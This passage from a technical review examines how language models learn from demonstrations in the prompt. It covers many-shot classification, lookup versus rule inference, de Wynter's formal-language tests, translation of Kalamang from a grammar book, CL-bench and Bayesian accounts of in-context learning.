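The two datasets with the most labels gained the most, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from covering more labels. Ten demonstrations can cover at most 10 of Clinic-150's 151 labels. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from this dataset, and accuracy levelled off fairly early. Part of the gain came because the models produced fewer nonexistent labels.

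### Looking up similar demonstrations

A model given 1,000 labelled customer questions could compare them to work out a better rule for classifying questions, or it could find the few demonstrations most like the new question and reuse their labels.

Bertsch and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by restricting attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on the text before it. Normally, the model's encoding of the 900th demonstration can reflect the 899 before it. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each block draw only on itself, the previous two blocks and the first block in the prompt. The new question could still draw on every demonstration. If the model had to compare demonstrations across the whole prompt to form its rule, this restriction should have greatly reduced performance.

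On Banking-77, letting demonstrations attend only to others in the same block of 50 kept 95% of the accuracy of unrestricted attention. When the researchers fixed the block size and added more blocks, accuracy rose sharply as long as each block held at least about ten demonstrations. With fewer than ten per block, accuracy was close to zero, so some local context was still necessary. The researchers concluded that long prompts help mainly because the model can use more demonstrations when answering the new question.

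The experiment is weaker evidence against rule learning than this conclusion suggests. With blocks of 50, the last demonstration can still attend directly to up to 199 others, and information can also pass from block to block through the network's layers. When answering the new question, the model can attend to all the demonstrations and might combine hundreds of them, which would be closer to fitting a rule than to copying the label of a similar demonstration.

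On Banking-77, the choice of demonstrations mattered less when there were more of them. Choosing the demonstrations most similar to each question beat choosing at random by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. A large random set probably already contains some similar questions, so searching for them helps less.

Zou and colleagues compared the damage from removing similar and dissimilar demonstrations:

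ratio = score without the least similar 10% / score without the most similar 10%

They averaged this ratio over seven prompt lengths. A model that scores 80 without the least similar demonstrations and 64 without the most similar ones has a ratio of 1.25, which suggests that it relies on close matches. Classification tasks had high ratios, even when the researchers replaced the removed demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Mathematics and summarisation tasks had ratios close to 1.

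Lookup explains in-context learning better for classification than for reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that similar demonstrations helped on Banking-77 but did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones on geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods. The paper argues that reasoning models learn procedures from the worked solutions rather than relying on lookup.

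Its most direct test replaced every solution in the geometry demonstrations with the solution to the first problem, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. With 128 demonstrations, this lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 479 problems, so the losses would be 6 and 12 problems. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.4 points with the right solutions and by 8.1 points with the wrong ones, so most of its improvement must have come from something other than the procedures in the solutions.

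### Order and preferences from training

In Bertsch and colleagues' classification tests, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many individual predictions as shuffling ten. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found almost no effect of order in Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, but it compared only average scores, not individual predictions.

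Some orders still reduce accuracy substantially. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations by label, accuracy was 25.7 points lower than with a random order. The gap grew with the number of demonstrations, because in a small set spread over 151 labels, few demonstrations share a label. Someone who pastes in demonstrations from a spreadsheet sorted by category would create the same problem by accident.

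With worked solutions, however, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that performance varied more across random orders as the number of solutions increased. The trend was less consistent when the paper compared an order in which the subject matter changes gradually with one in which it changes abruptly. As the number of demonstrations rose from 16 to 128, the gradual order's advantage on geometry fell from 7.7 to 0.6 points for GPT-5.2 but grew from 0.2 to 2.5 points for Qwen3-14B.

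More demonstrations might also help a model overcome preferences learned in training. Kossen and colleagues found that models stayed less certain about flipped labels than ordinary ones, even with the longest prompts the models could take. But Agarwal and colleagues, who could use much longer prompts, reported that many demonstrations can override such preferences.

Baek and colleagues tested the balance between training and demonstrations in another way, by giving some demonstrations wrong outputs taken from other demonstrations. Performance held up fairly well while fewer than a quarter were wrong, and then declined. It declined more on translation into languages such as Bemba and Ewe, which the models probably knew less well. This fits the idea that a model depends more on its demonstrations when training has taught it less. But random errors don't follow a consistent rule, so the test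 can't show how many demonstrations it takes to replace a rule learned in training.

### Estimating how many demonstrations are enough

Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, tried to estimate the necessary number without testing every prompt length. They call in-context learning stable at K demonstrations if two independently drawn sets of that size usually lead to nearly the same answer probabilities:

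Pr(d(p, p′) ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − ξ

Here p and p′ are the model's probabilities under the two sets, d is the distance between them, τ is the largest acceptable distance, and ξ is the acceptable failure rate. With ξ = 0.1, the probabilities must be within τ of each other at least nine times in ten.

Measuring stability directly took 20,000 prompts for every value of K, because the paper drew 50 pairs of demonstration sets for each of 200 questions. The paper's substitute, which needs less computation, uses a separate model to turn each demonstration's input into a list of numbers that represents a point in space. It then calculates how well the demonstrations cover the least covered direction in that space. For example, if every review in a prompt is about a comedy, the direction that separates comedies from documentaries will be barely covered.

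The link to stability comes from treating the model as if it performed ridge regression, a statistical method that fits a weighted sum to data while keeping the weights small. With poor coverage in one direction, a few different demonstrations can change the fitted weights a lot. The number needed grows roughly as

K ∝ scale² × effective dimension × log(1/ξ) / margin²

The scale reflects how large the numbers are, and the effective dimension reflects how many independent ways the inputs vary. The margin is the difference between the coverage the task's inputs would provide in the long run and the coverage the user requires. Inputs that vary in more independent ways therefore need more demonstrations, and halving the margin quadruples the number of demonstrations needed.

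Wang and Xia compared their estimates with the point at which accuracy stopped rising, using six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimates were about 1.3 to 2.5 times too high. They were closest on simple classification and furthest off on questions the model answered from retrieved documents. After Wang and Xia scaled the estimates by a factor fitted on other tasks, they were 2% to 20% too high. When they measured stability directly, it required 8 to 32 demonstrations, depending on the task and the tolerance, and the estimate matched in all six cases.

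That agreement is hard to trust, because some of the paper's figures conflict. The point at which accuracy levels off can't depend on the tolerance τ, yet the paper gives it as 16 demonstrations for one value of τ and 8 for another on the same task. The paper also reports that raising the coverage target reduced the estimate from 95 to 25, although its formula implies an 81-fold increase. And the estimate doesn't depend on the labels, so it would be the same for sorting reviews by sentiment as for sorting them by an obscure rule.

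### Where performance levels off or falls

Zou and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 tasks with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily as they added demonstrations, and summarisation improved more slowly. Translation and reasoning showed no clear trend.

Later studies found the same weakness on reasoning tasks. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared 8 demonstrations with 400 on two sets of mathematics problems. With 400, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.3% on MATH500 and barely changed on GSM8K (94.5% to 95.1%). The longer prompts also led to more answers in the wrong format. On 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, Bornschein and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B scored 64.6% with 30 examples available and 64.2% with about 150, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 72.8% to 76.6%.

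Even classification doesn't always benefit from more demonstrations. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested small open models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative demonstrations worked as well as larger sets or better, though the effect depended on the model and dataset. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that on MNLI, one of the same datasets, Qwen2.5-7B ranked first among the tested models with 4 demonstrations and last with 128.

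On reasoning tasks, whether more demonstrations help depends on the kind of model. According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, adding worked solutions could make Llama 3.3 70B less accurate at mathematics, while the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently. The paper's results for two other reasoning models are more mixed.

| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
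| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, detective novels | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, detective novels | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

GPT-5.2 improved steadily only on the detective novels, the task on which Qwen3-14B got worse. Eight times as many demonstrations made no difference to GPT-5.2's performance on geometry.

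Very long prompts can also reduce performance. Baek and colleagues found that performance generally began to fall once demonstrations filled more than a quarter of the context window. They repeated demonstrations when a dataset ran out, so some of these prompts grew longer without adding anything new. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models built for million-token prompts did sharply worse on mathematics questions beyond 900 demonstrations. De Wynter found that performance peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations.

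Larger models did not necessarily handle long prompts better. On tasks that depend on similar demonstrations, Zou and colleagues found some of the largest drops in performance in Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 70B. Only GLM-4, with 9 billion weights, kept improving beyond 64,000 tokens. On tasks that depend on the whole set of demonstrations, many models performed poorly with prompts of just 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

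Performance also levels off less regularly than average curves suggest. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that most of the average gain came from the first eight demonstrations, but the best number varied widely between individual sequences. A developer using one fixed sequence therefore needs to test it at several lengths.

Generated demonstrations can help a little when real ones are scarce. Baek and colleagues had Gemini write 3,000 demonstrations per task and kept the better half. Adding these to the originals raised the average score from 65.0% to 69.6% on reasoning and from 53.9% to 56.0% on classification. The generated demonstrations did worse than the originals when used alone.

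### Cost per query

Without caching, the model must reprocess every demonstration for each query. A Banking-77 demonstration averages about 27 tokens, so eight take up roughly 220 tokens and 1,000 take up 27,400. A worked geometry solution can be about 30 times as long, so 128 of them can take up more than 100,000 tokens.

Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work by processing the demonstrations once and storing the intermediate results for later queries that begin with the same text. Baek and colleagues explain that this reduces the attention work per query from on the order of n² to k × n, where n is the number of tokens in the demonstrations and k is the number in the new question. For 27,400 tokens of demonstrations and a 30-token question, caching cuts this work by a factor of roughly 900.

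The saving depends on keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed, because choosing similar demonstrations for each question means processing a new set each time. Bertsch and colleagues found that, with their longest prompts, using a fixed random set lowered accuracy by at most 5 points compared with choosing similar demonstrations for each question. Baek and colleagues compared four selection methods with random choice, using 64 demonstrations, and found a significant improvement in only 18 of 216 comparisons. They attribute the difference between the two studies to the larger number of demonstrations that their models could take. That explanation fits poorly, because they used only 64 demonstrations in this comparison, while Bertsch and colleagues still saw a benefit from choosing similar ones at 1,500.

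Cached demonstrations still add computation, because each token of the question and answer has to attend to all of them. If the priority is to keep computation low at inference, Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000. With reasoning models, a longer prompt can offset some of the computation it adds by shortening the output. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens on geometry with 128 demonstrations than with 16. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* proposes reducing computation by condensing the demonstrations into a short set of notes. On the paper's mathematics and science tests, the notes did better than hundreds of demonstrations but no better than eight.

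## Can a model learn a new task from its prompt and apply it to unfamiliar inputs?

A model can sort bank customers' questions well by reusing the label of the most similar demonstration, but this method fails when an input resembles none of the demonstrations. The model then needs the rule behind the labels, and a few demonstrations often fit more than one rule. In the prompt below, four strings of zeros and ones have labels and the fifth does not.

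```
0110: 1
10010: 0
11011: 0
001100: 1
011100:
```

Two rules fit the four demonstrations. In one, the label is 1 when a string has an even number of zeros. In the other, it is 1 when the string has an even number of characters. The fifth string has three zeros and six characters, so its label is 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

The two rules agree on every string with an even number of ones, which includes all four demonstrations. Suppose the correct rule is the one about zeros, but the model has learned the one about length. It will score 100% on more strings like the demonstrations and 0% on strings with an odd number of ones, so only a test under distribution shift would reveal the mistake.

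### De Wynter's nine tasks

De Wynter built tests of this kind for nine tasks, including the one about an even number of zeros, called parity. The four models tested were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral 8x7B, all from 2023 or 2024. Each prompt contained 0 to 100 demonstrations, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. A program generated the inputs, mostly from arbitrary symbols, so a model might have learned a task's rule in training, but its training data probably didn't include the individual inputs.

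Eight of the nine tasks have yes-or-no answers. Six of these need only a finite-state automaton, an idealised machine that reads the input once from left to right and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Parity takes two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". On the string 011100, the machine starts in "even" and switches to "odd" at the first zero. The three ones don't change its state. It switches back to "even" at the second zero and ends in "odd" after the third, so the label is 0. Two more tasks also need a stack, a memory that gives the machine access only to the item it stored most recently.

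The program chose each symbol at random, using fixed probabilities for which symbol could follow which. De Wynter used one set of probabilities, P, for the demonstrations, and tested on P and four other sets. In those four, the largest difference from P in any single probability, written δ, was 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. For many tasks, a larger δ made the inputs longer. The average pattern-matching string grew from 40 characters to 179. Parity strings stayed at 17 or 18 characters, and only the way zeros and ones followed each other changed.

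About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%. De Wynter also varied what accompanied the demonstrations. Some prompts had no instructions, while others stated the rule, gave code for generating the data, or used instructions improved by an automatic search. Chain-of-thought prompts added a step-by-step solution to each demonstration. In one control, random text such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" replaced the instructions.

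### Accuracy on the nine tasks

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the models, for the best ordinary prompt and the best prompt with nonsense instructions. The last column gives the accuracy of the best simple classifier, for the tasks where de Wynter trained one.

| Task | Question for the model | Ordinary prompt | Nonsense instructions | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
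| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Hamiltonian path | Does the path visit every point of a network exactly once? | 89 | 68 | – |
| Vending machine, check | Is this final balance right? | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Maze, gap | Do these moves fill the gap in the path? | 77 | 74 | – |
| Stack | Do these operations turn one string into the other? | 73 | 56 | 72 |
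| Maze, whole path | Do these moves lead from start to exit? | 63 | 54 | – |
| Reversal | Is the second part the first part backwards? | 61 | 51 | 72 |
| Vending machine, sum | What is the final balance? | 16 | 8 | – |

The models effectively solved pattern matching, where the highest expected accuracy was 95%. They did worst at computing the vending machine's balance, which they could hardly do at all. This failure probably has little to do with learning. The ordinary instructions listed the prices, but outside the chain-of-thought prompts a model had at most three tokens for its answer, so it had to add up a long series of payments and purchases without writing out any steps. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for two tasks, 85% for Hamiltonian paths and 83% for checking the vending machine's balance.)

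De Wynter considers the uneven scores important. Pattern matching and maze solving both need only a finite-state automaton, so a general procedure for learning such tasks should handle both, yet their scores were 31 points apart. But tasks in the same formal class can differ greatly in difficulty. An automaton needs just seven states to detect "abcabb", whereas to solve a maze, the model had to read more than 400 characters of text as a two-dimensional grid.

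With enough demonstrations, models given nonsense instructions scored within 3 points of the best ordinary prompt on four tasks: pattern matching, parity, the maze with a gap and the vending-machine check. De Wynter also counts Hamiltonian paths and stacks as matches because the results lie within about one standard deviation of each other. But the gaps on those two tasks were 21 and 17 points, and the standard deviations were as large as 20. On reversal, models with nonsense instructions were guessing.

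The cases where nonsense text worked are evidence of learning. A text about zumpuses gives no hint that zeros matter, so a model that reached 80% on parity must have found something useful in the demonstrations, though not necessarily the rule. A small neural network scored 95% on parity, the highest score possible, although such networks usually struggle to learn parity from random strings. The generated strings may therefore have contained an easier pattern, which the language models could also have used.

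The simple classifiers (decision trees, small neural networks and a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples) beat the average language model on parity, reversal and the vending-machine check. They had the advantage of training on 2,000 examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompt contained. The best single language model beat the classifiers on every task given to both except parity.

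One control suggests that GPT-4o learned little from the labels in its prompts. When every demonstration had the same label, its average accuracy on the yes-or-no tasks was 48% without instructions and 63% with the rule stated. With both labels present, the figures were 47% and 62%. Demonstrations with a single label cannot show what separates a 0 from a 1, so a model that learned from the labels should have done better when it saw both. However, these averages cover all prompt lengths, including prompts with no demonstrations, so they could hide some learning in the longer prompts.

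### Losses under distribution shift

For each kind of prompt, de Wynter fitted a straight line to accuracy across the five test sets. Accuracy fell slightly, by an average of 0.6 points from one test set to the next, or about 2.4 points between the most familiar inputs and the least familiar. (The paper doesn't state the unit of the slopes, but points per test set fits the standard deviations it reports.) The average drop per test set was 0.4 points for prompts with demonstrations alone and 1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts. The largest drop was for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompts, at 2.7 points per test set, or about 11 in all. Some of these averages include tasks on which accuracy was already close to chance and could not fall much further.

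De Wynter attributes the chain-of-thought losses to worked solutions tying a model more closely to the kind of input they come from. That may be right, but the limit on output is a simpler explanation. The worked solutions for pattern matching go through the string one character at a time, giving each character a line such as "We read 'a'. It is a match" and an updated tally. At roughly 20 tokens per character, the limit of 1,024 tokens was enough for about 50 characters. The average string had 40 characters in the most familiar test set, 62 in the third and 179 in the last. Even a model that followed the procedure perfectly would have run out of tokens before answering on most of the long strings, and de Wynter scored any answer the software could not read as wrong.

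De Wynter's check fits this explanation. Leaving out unreadable answers raised the average accuracy of chain-of-thought prompts from 46% to 56% and made their sensitivity to the shift hard to see. There is good reason to count unreadable answers, since they are useless to a user and a model that gave only one readable answer in a thousand would otherwise score 100% if that answer happened to be right. But an unreadable answer reveals much less than a wrong one about whether the model had learned the rule.

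The study left out reasoning models, which could have counted zeros or traced a path step by step. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain uneven across tasks and sensitive to distribution shift. Lepori and colleagues found that reasoning models could not reliably use novel patterns from the prompt, which gives this prediction some support, although their tasks were different.

### A stricter definition of learning

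De Wynter's verdict also depends on a definition. The usual one in computer science is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner receives examples drawn at random from a distribution P, with labels from an unknown rule c, and produces a predictor h. Its error is the probability of a wrong label on a new input from the same distribution:

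error(h) = Pr(h(x) ≠ c(x)), with x drawn from P

The learner PAC-learns a class of rules if, for every rule in the class and every P,

Pr(error(h) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − ξ

for any error rate ε and failure rate ξ that one cares to set. The computation it needs may grow only moderately (polynomially) as the inputs get larger and as ε and ξ get smaller. With ε = 0.05 and ξ = 0.1, at least nine out of ten random sets of examples must lead to a predictor that mislabels no more than 5% of new inputs.

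P can be any distribution, but the demonstrations and the new inputs both come from it. In the five-string example, a model that had learned the rule about length would pass this test as long as P produced only strings with an even number of ones. De Wynter instead requires low error on every test distribution, however different it is from the one behind the demonstrations.

Hardly any learner could meet the requirement to succeed on every distribution, if it is taken literally. If a predictor mislabels even one string, its error is 100% on a test distribution that always produces that string. Success on every distribution therefore requires never being wrong, which leaves no room for the "approximately" in "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The experiments were less demanding than the definition, because they used only four shifted distributions per task. A model can meet Valiant's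 standard without meeting de Wynter's. Wies and colleagues also based their proof on PAC learning, so they and de Wynter can agree that in-context learning satisfies a mathematical definition of learning while using different definitions.

The low scores on mazes and reversals don't depend on this argument. The shift lowered scores by only a few points on average, so the models must have been inaccurate on these tasks even when the inputs were of the same kind as the demonstrations.

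The abstract of the paper's first version, from September 2025, calls in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm" with a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. The fourth version concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning but empirically "relatively weak". The results could support either description, "effective" for pattern matching and "relatively weak" for mazes.

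### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Artificial strings give researchers control, but tasks such as counting zeros have little practical use. A more natural test is to have a model translate an unfamiliar language, such as Kalamang, which has almost no presence on the web. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, based on a linguist's 500-page grammar of Kalamang. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the benchmark supplies the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English. Tanzer and colleagues reported that models with long context windows could translate with this material in the prompt, which suggested that a model could learn a language from a description of its rules.

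However, a grammar book also illustrates its rules with translated sentences, which can serve as demonstrations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into its translated examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and its explanations. They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper version of Google's long-context model at the time, and had it translate 100 short sentences. The table gives chrF++ scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

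| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Its sentence pairs, without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Its sentence pairs, with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
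| Five similar sentence pairs for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The book's explanations helped a model that had nothing else, but a word list with a ninth as many tokens helped at least as much. Adding the explanations to the examples made no difference for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, giving the model five sentence pairs for each word of the sentence, chosen for their similarity, scored 4.5 points higher than giving it the whole book and took up less than 1% of the space. Aycock and colleagues concluded that the model learned almost entirely from translated sentences.

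The evidence is less one-sided for translation into Kalamang. The model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with only the book's examples. Aycock and colleagues attribute only 0.7 points to the explanations because they compared the book with sentence pairs that included glosses. A gloss is a linguist's note under each word that gives its meaning and grammatical role, such as marking "fish" as the object of a verb, so glosses are a compact form of grammatical description. Adding them to the bare sentence pairs raised the score by 7.1 points, so the model does seem to have used grammar in this form.

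Aycock and colleagues could also predict a prompt's score from the share of the test vocabulary it contained, and no prompt departed significantly from the trend. This supports the idea that the model mainly needed words. But with few prompts and 100 test sentences, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

The test was repeated on Nepali and Guarani, languages that were in Gemini's training data. For translation into Guarani, adding a grammar book to the prompt lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, and adding only the book's examples lowered it to 25.8.

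Aycock and colleagues also tested whether the model could use grammar for a task other than translation, by having it tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words out of order. The best prompt combined the translated examples with a list of the language's general features, such as its usual word order, and scored up to 3% higher than the examples alone. They therefore limit their conclusion to translation and do not claim that models can't learn from books.

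Whichever part of the book produced the gain, it can't come from recognising a familiar language. Gemini's score rose from 11 to 39 with a few well-chosen sentences, so it took Kalamang words from the prompt and used them. That falls well short of learning the language, since looking up words and imitating similar sentences would produce much of the same gain.

### CL-bench

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to reasoning models and many kinds of unfamiliar material. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have from training. Some experts invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, while others altered real facts or used obscure or very recent sources. Each context comes with several tasks, for a total of 1,899. A model that attempted the tasks without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of them.

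Dou and colleagues test what they call "context learning". They distinguish it from in-context learning, by which they mean picking up simple patterns from demonstrations. Most of their contexts state the necessary facts and rules outright.

Ten models from 2025, all set to reason before answering, solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer added only 2.5 points. The paper breaks down some models' results by input length, and all of those models did worse as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs.

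These percentages understate how good the answers were, because an answer passes only if it meets every requirement, and there are 17 on average. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it would meet all 17 only about 24% of the time. In one task, the context was a fictional drone company's manual, and the user demanded an urgent delivery using a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly replied that no such function existed. But the alternative it offered left out a mandatory airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four requirements, so it failed. The model had clearly learned part of the manual, but a real operator could not have used its answer.

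A language model, GPT-5.1, also graded the answers. Human annotators checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with more than 90%. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because if models solve only 17% of the tasks, a grader that graded every answer as incorrect would be right more than 80% of the time.

In the paper's error analysis, the models ignored something in the context in 55% to 66% of failed answers and misapplied something in 60% to 66%. They also broke a formatting instruction in at least a third. These figures overlap because one answer can have several faults. The stronger models ignored less of the context than the weaker ones but misapplied it about as often.

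All ten models now have successors, so 23.7% doesn't indicate the best current score. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists 20.5% for MiniMax M3, but the page describes a test of coding and agents, so this may be a different benchmark with the same name. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for helping models use a context scored only slightly higher on CL-bench than putting the whole context in the prompt.

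### Stated rules and inferred rules

With demonstrations alone, the model has to work out the rule and then apply it, and we can't tell from a wrong answer which step failed. Stating the rule removes the first step. In the example with five strings, the sentence "the label is 1 if the number of zeros is even" would rule out the guess about length, and the model would only have to count correctly.

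De Wynter's results partly separate inferring a rule from applying it, because some prompts stated the rule and others contained only nonsense and demonstrations. On parity, the best score was 80% with either kind of prompt. Stating the rule didn't raise the best score, so the remaining mistakes probably came from applying it, which is plausible because the models had to count zeros without writing anything down. On Hamiltonian paths, the best score was 89% with the rule stated and 68% with nonsense instead. The models could apply this rule well when given it, so many of their mistakes without it must have come from failing to infer it.

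For Kalamang, demonstrations helped more than stated rules. The rule about zeros is enough to label every string, but translation requires much more than a rule about word endings. The model also needs to know the words and combine many rules in a single sentence, and translated sentences show both.

Dou and colleagues compared how well models infer a law with how well they apply one, and concluded that inferring is harder. Models solved about 18% of the tasks in the three categories where the context states the knowledge or procedure, and about 12% in the fourth, where they must infer the law from experimental data, observational data or simulated environments.

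The breakdown of the fourth category does not support that conclusion well. On experimental data, where a model has to find a law in measurements, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both above their scores on the whole benchmark. Observational data and simulated environments lowered the category's average. Contexts in this category were also the longest, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the others, and longer inputs lowered scores in every category. Tasks with stated rules also varied in difficulty. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of those about regulations, while most models solved under 15% of those about invented mathematics.

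CL-bench requires models to infer little from examples. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* traced 71.6% of the requirements it examined to explicit statements in the task or context and only 2% to implicit examples. The benchmark's low scores are therefore mostly evidence that models have trouble following long, detailed instructions. Testing how much harder inference is would require giving a model the same measurements twice, once with the law behind them written out and once without it.

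## What does a transformer compute from the demonstrations?

Researchers have proposed three kinds of explanation for how a model gets from the demonstrations to its answer. In one, the model infers which task in its training text the demonstrations most probably come from. In another, the network's layers carry out a learning algorithm, such as fitting a line to data. The third comes from examining the internals of language models to find the components that in-context learning depends on.

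### Inference over tasks from training

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from a property of ordinary text. A document usually keeps to one subject and one form, so a model predicts its later words better if it can tell from the earlier ones what kind of document it is. They call this hidden property the concept. Their example of a prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". If the concept is a biography that gives people's nationalities, the next word should be "Polish". The model cannot be sure of the concept, so its prediction is an average over all of them:

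p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The last factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's probability before the prompt is read (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept.

For example, suppose training has left a model with prior odds of 1 to 9 that "positive" and "negative" have swapped meanings, and that 90% of labels follow whichever rule is correct. A demonstration with a flipped label then has a probability of 0.9 under the flipped rule and 0.1 under the ordinary rule, so each one multiplies the odds of the flipped rule by 9.

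| Flipped demonstrations | Odds of the flipped rule | Probability of the flipped rule | Probability of a flipped label on a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 89% |

The last column averages the two rules, because a mistaken label could appear under either. A stronger preference from training would delay the change but not prevent it. With prior odds of 1 to 6,561, four flipped demonstrations would bring the odds to even, and a fifth would change the answer.

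The same arithmetic explains why random labels often did little damage in Min and colleagues' experiments. If half the labels are flipped, the factors of 9 and 1/9 cancel and the odds return to the prior, which favours the ordinary meaning. The arithmetic does not explain Kossen and colleagues' finding that certainty about flipped labels levelled off below certainty about ordinary ones, because in the calculation both approach 90%.

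### What the theorem assumes

A prompt is strange text, which makes the inference harder. Biographies tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt above jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each jump is improbable under every concept and can count as evidence for the wrong one. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed anyway. To measure how a wrong concept θ compares with the right one, θ*, after n demonstrations, they used

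r(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

The weight of θ relative to θ* is proportional to exp(n × r(θ)), where n is the number of demonstrations. If each demonstration contains more evidence about the concept than the jumps add in noise, r(θ) is negative and the weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. At r = −0.5, ten demonstrations multiply the weight by about 0.007. The prediction then approaches the best possible one. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more evidence per jump, and some of that evidence is in the inputs, not the labels.

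The proof assumes that training documents come from hidden Markov models, which step through hidden states and produce a token at each. It also assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurred in training. So the theorem covers task recognition but not new tasks.

To test the theory, the researchers generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, or when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, did better than transformers of every size tested. In one setting with 64 demonstrations, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and a 16-layer transformer 84.7%. At least in this artificial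 language, in-context learning came from the structure of the text and did not require a transformer.

### Is the inference really Bayesian?

Multiplying odds gives the same result in any order, so a model that treated its demonstrations as independent evidence would give the same answer if a user rearranged them. Such a model could still reasonably be somewhat sensitive to format, because a colon or a line break can be evidence about what kind of document it is reading. But it is hard to believe that two missing colons are enough evidence to explain the jump in accuracy that Sclar and colleagues found.

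The transformers that Xie and colleagues trained were also sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. The researchers tried all 24 orders of ten sets of four demonstrations, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set. They used a four-layer model, which had learned the training text less well than the deeper ones and so did not meet the theorem's assumption of a perfect fit. The swings may therefore reflect a poor approximation to Bayesian inference, but real language models also only approximate it.

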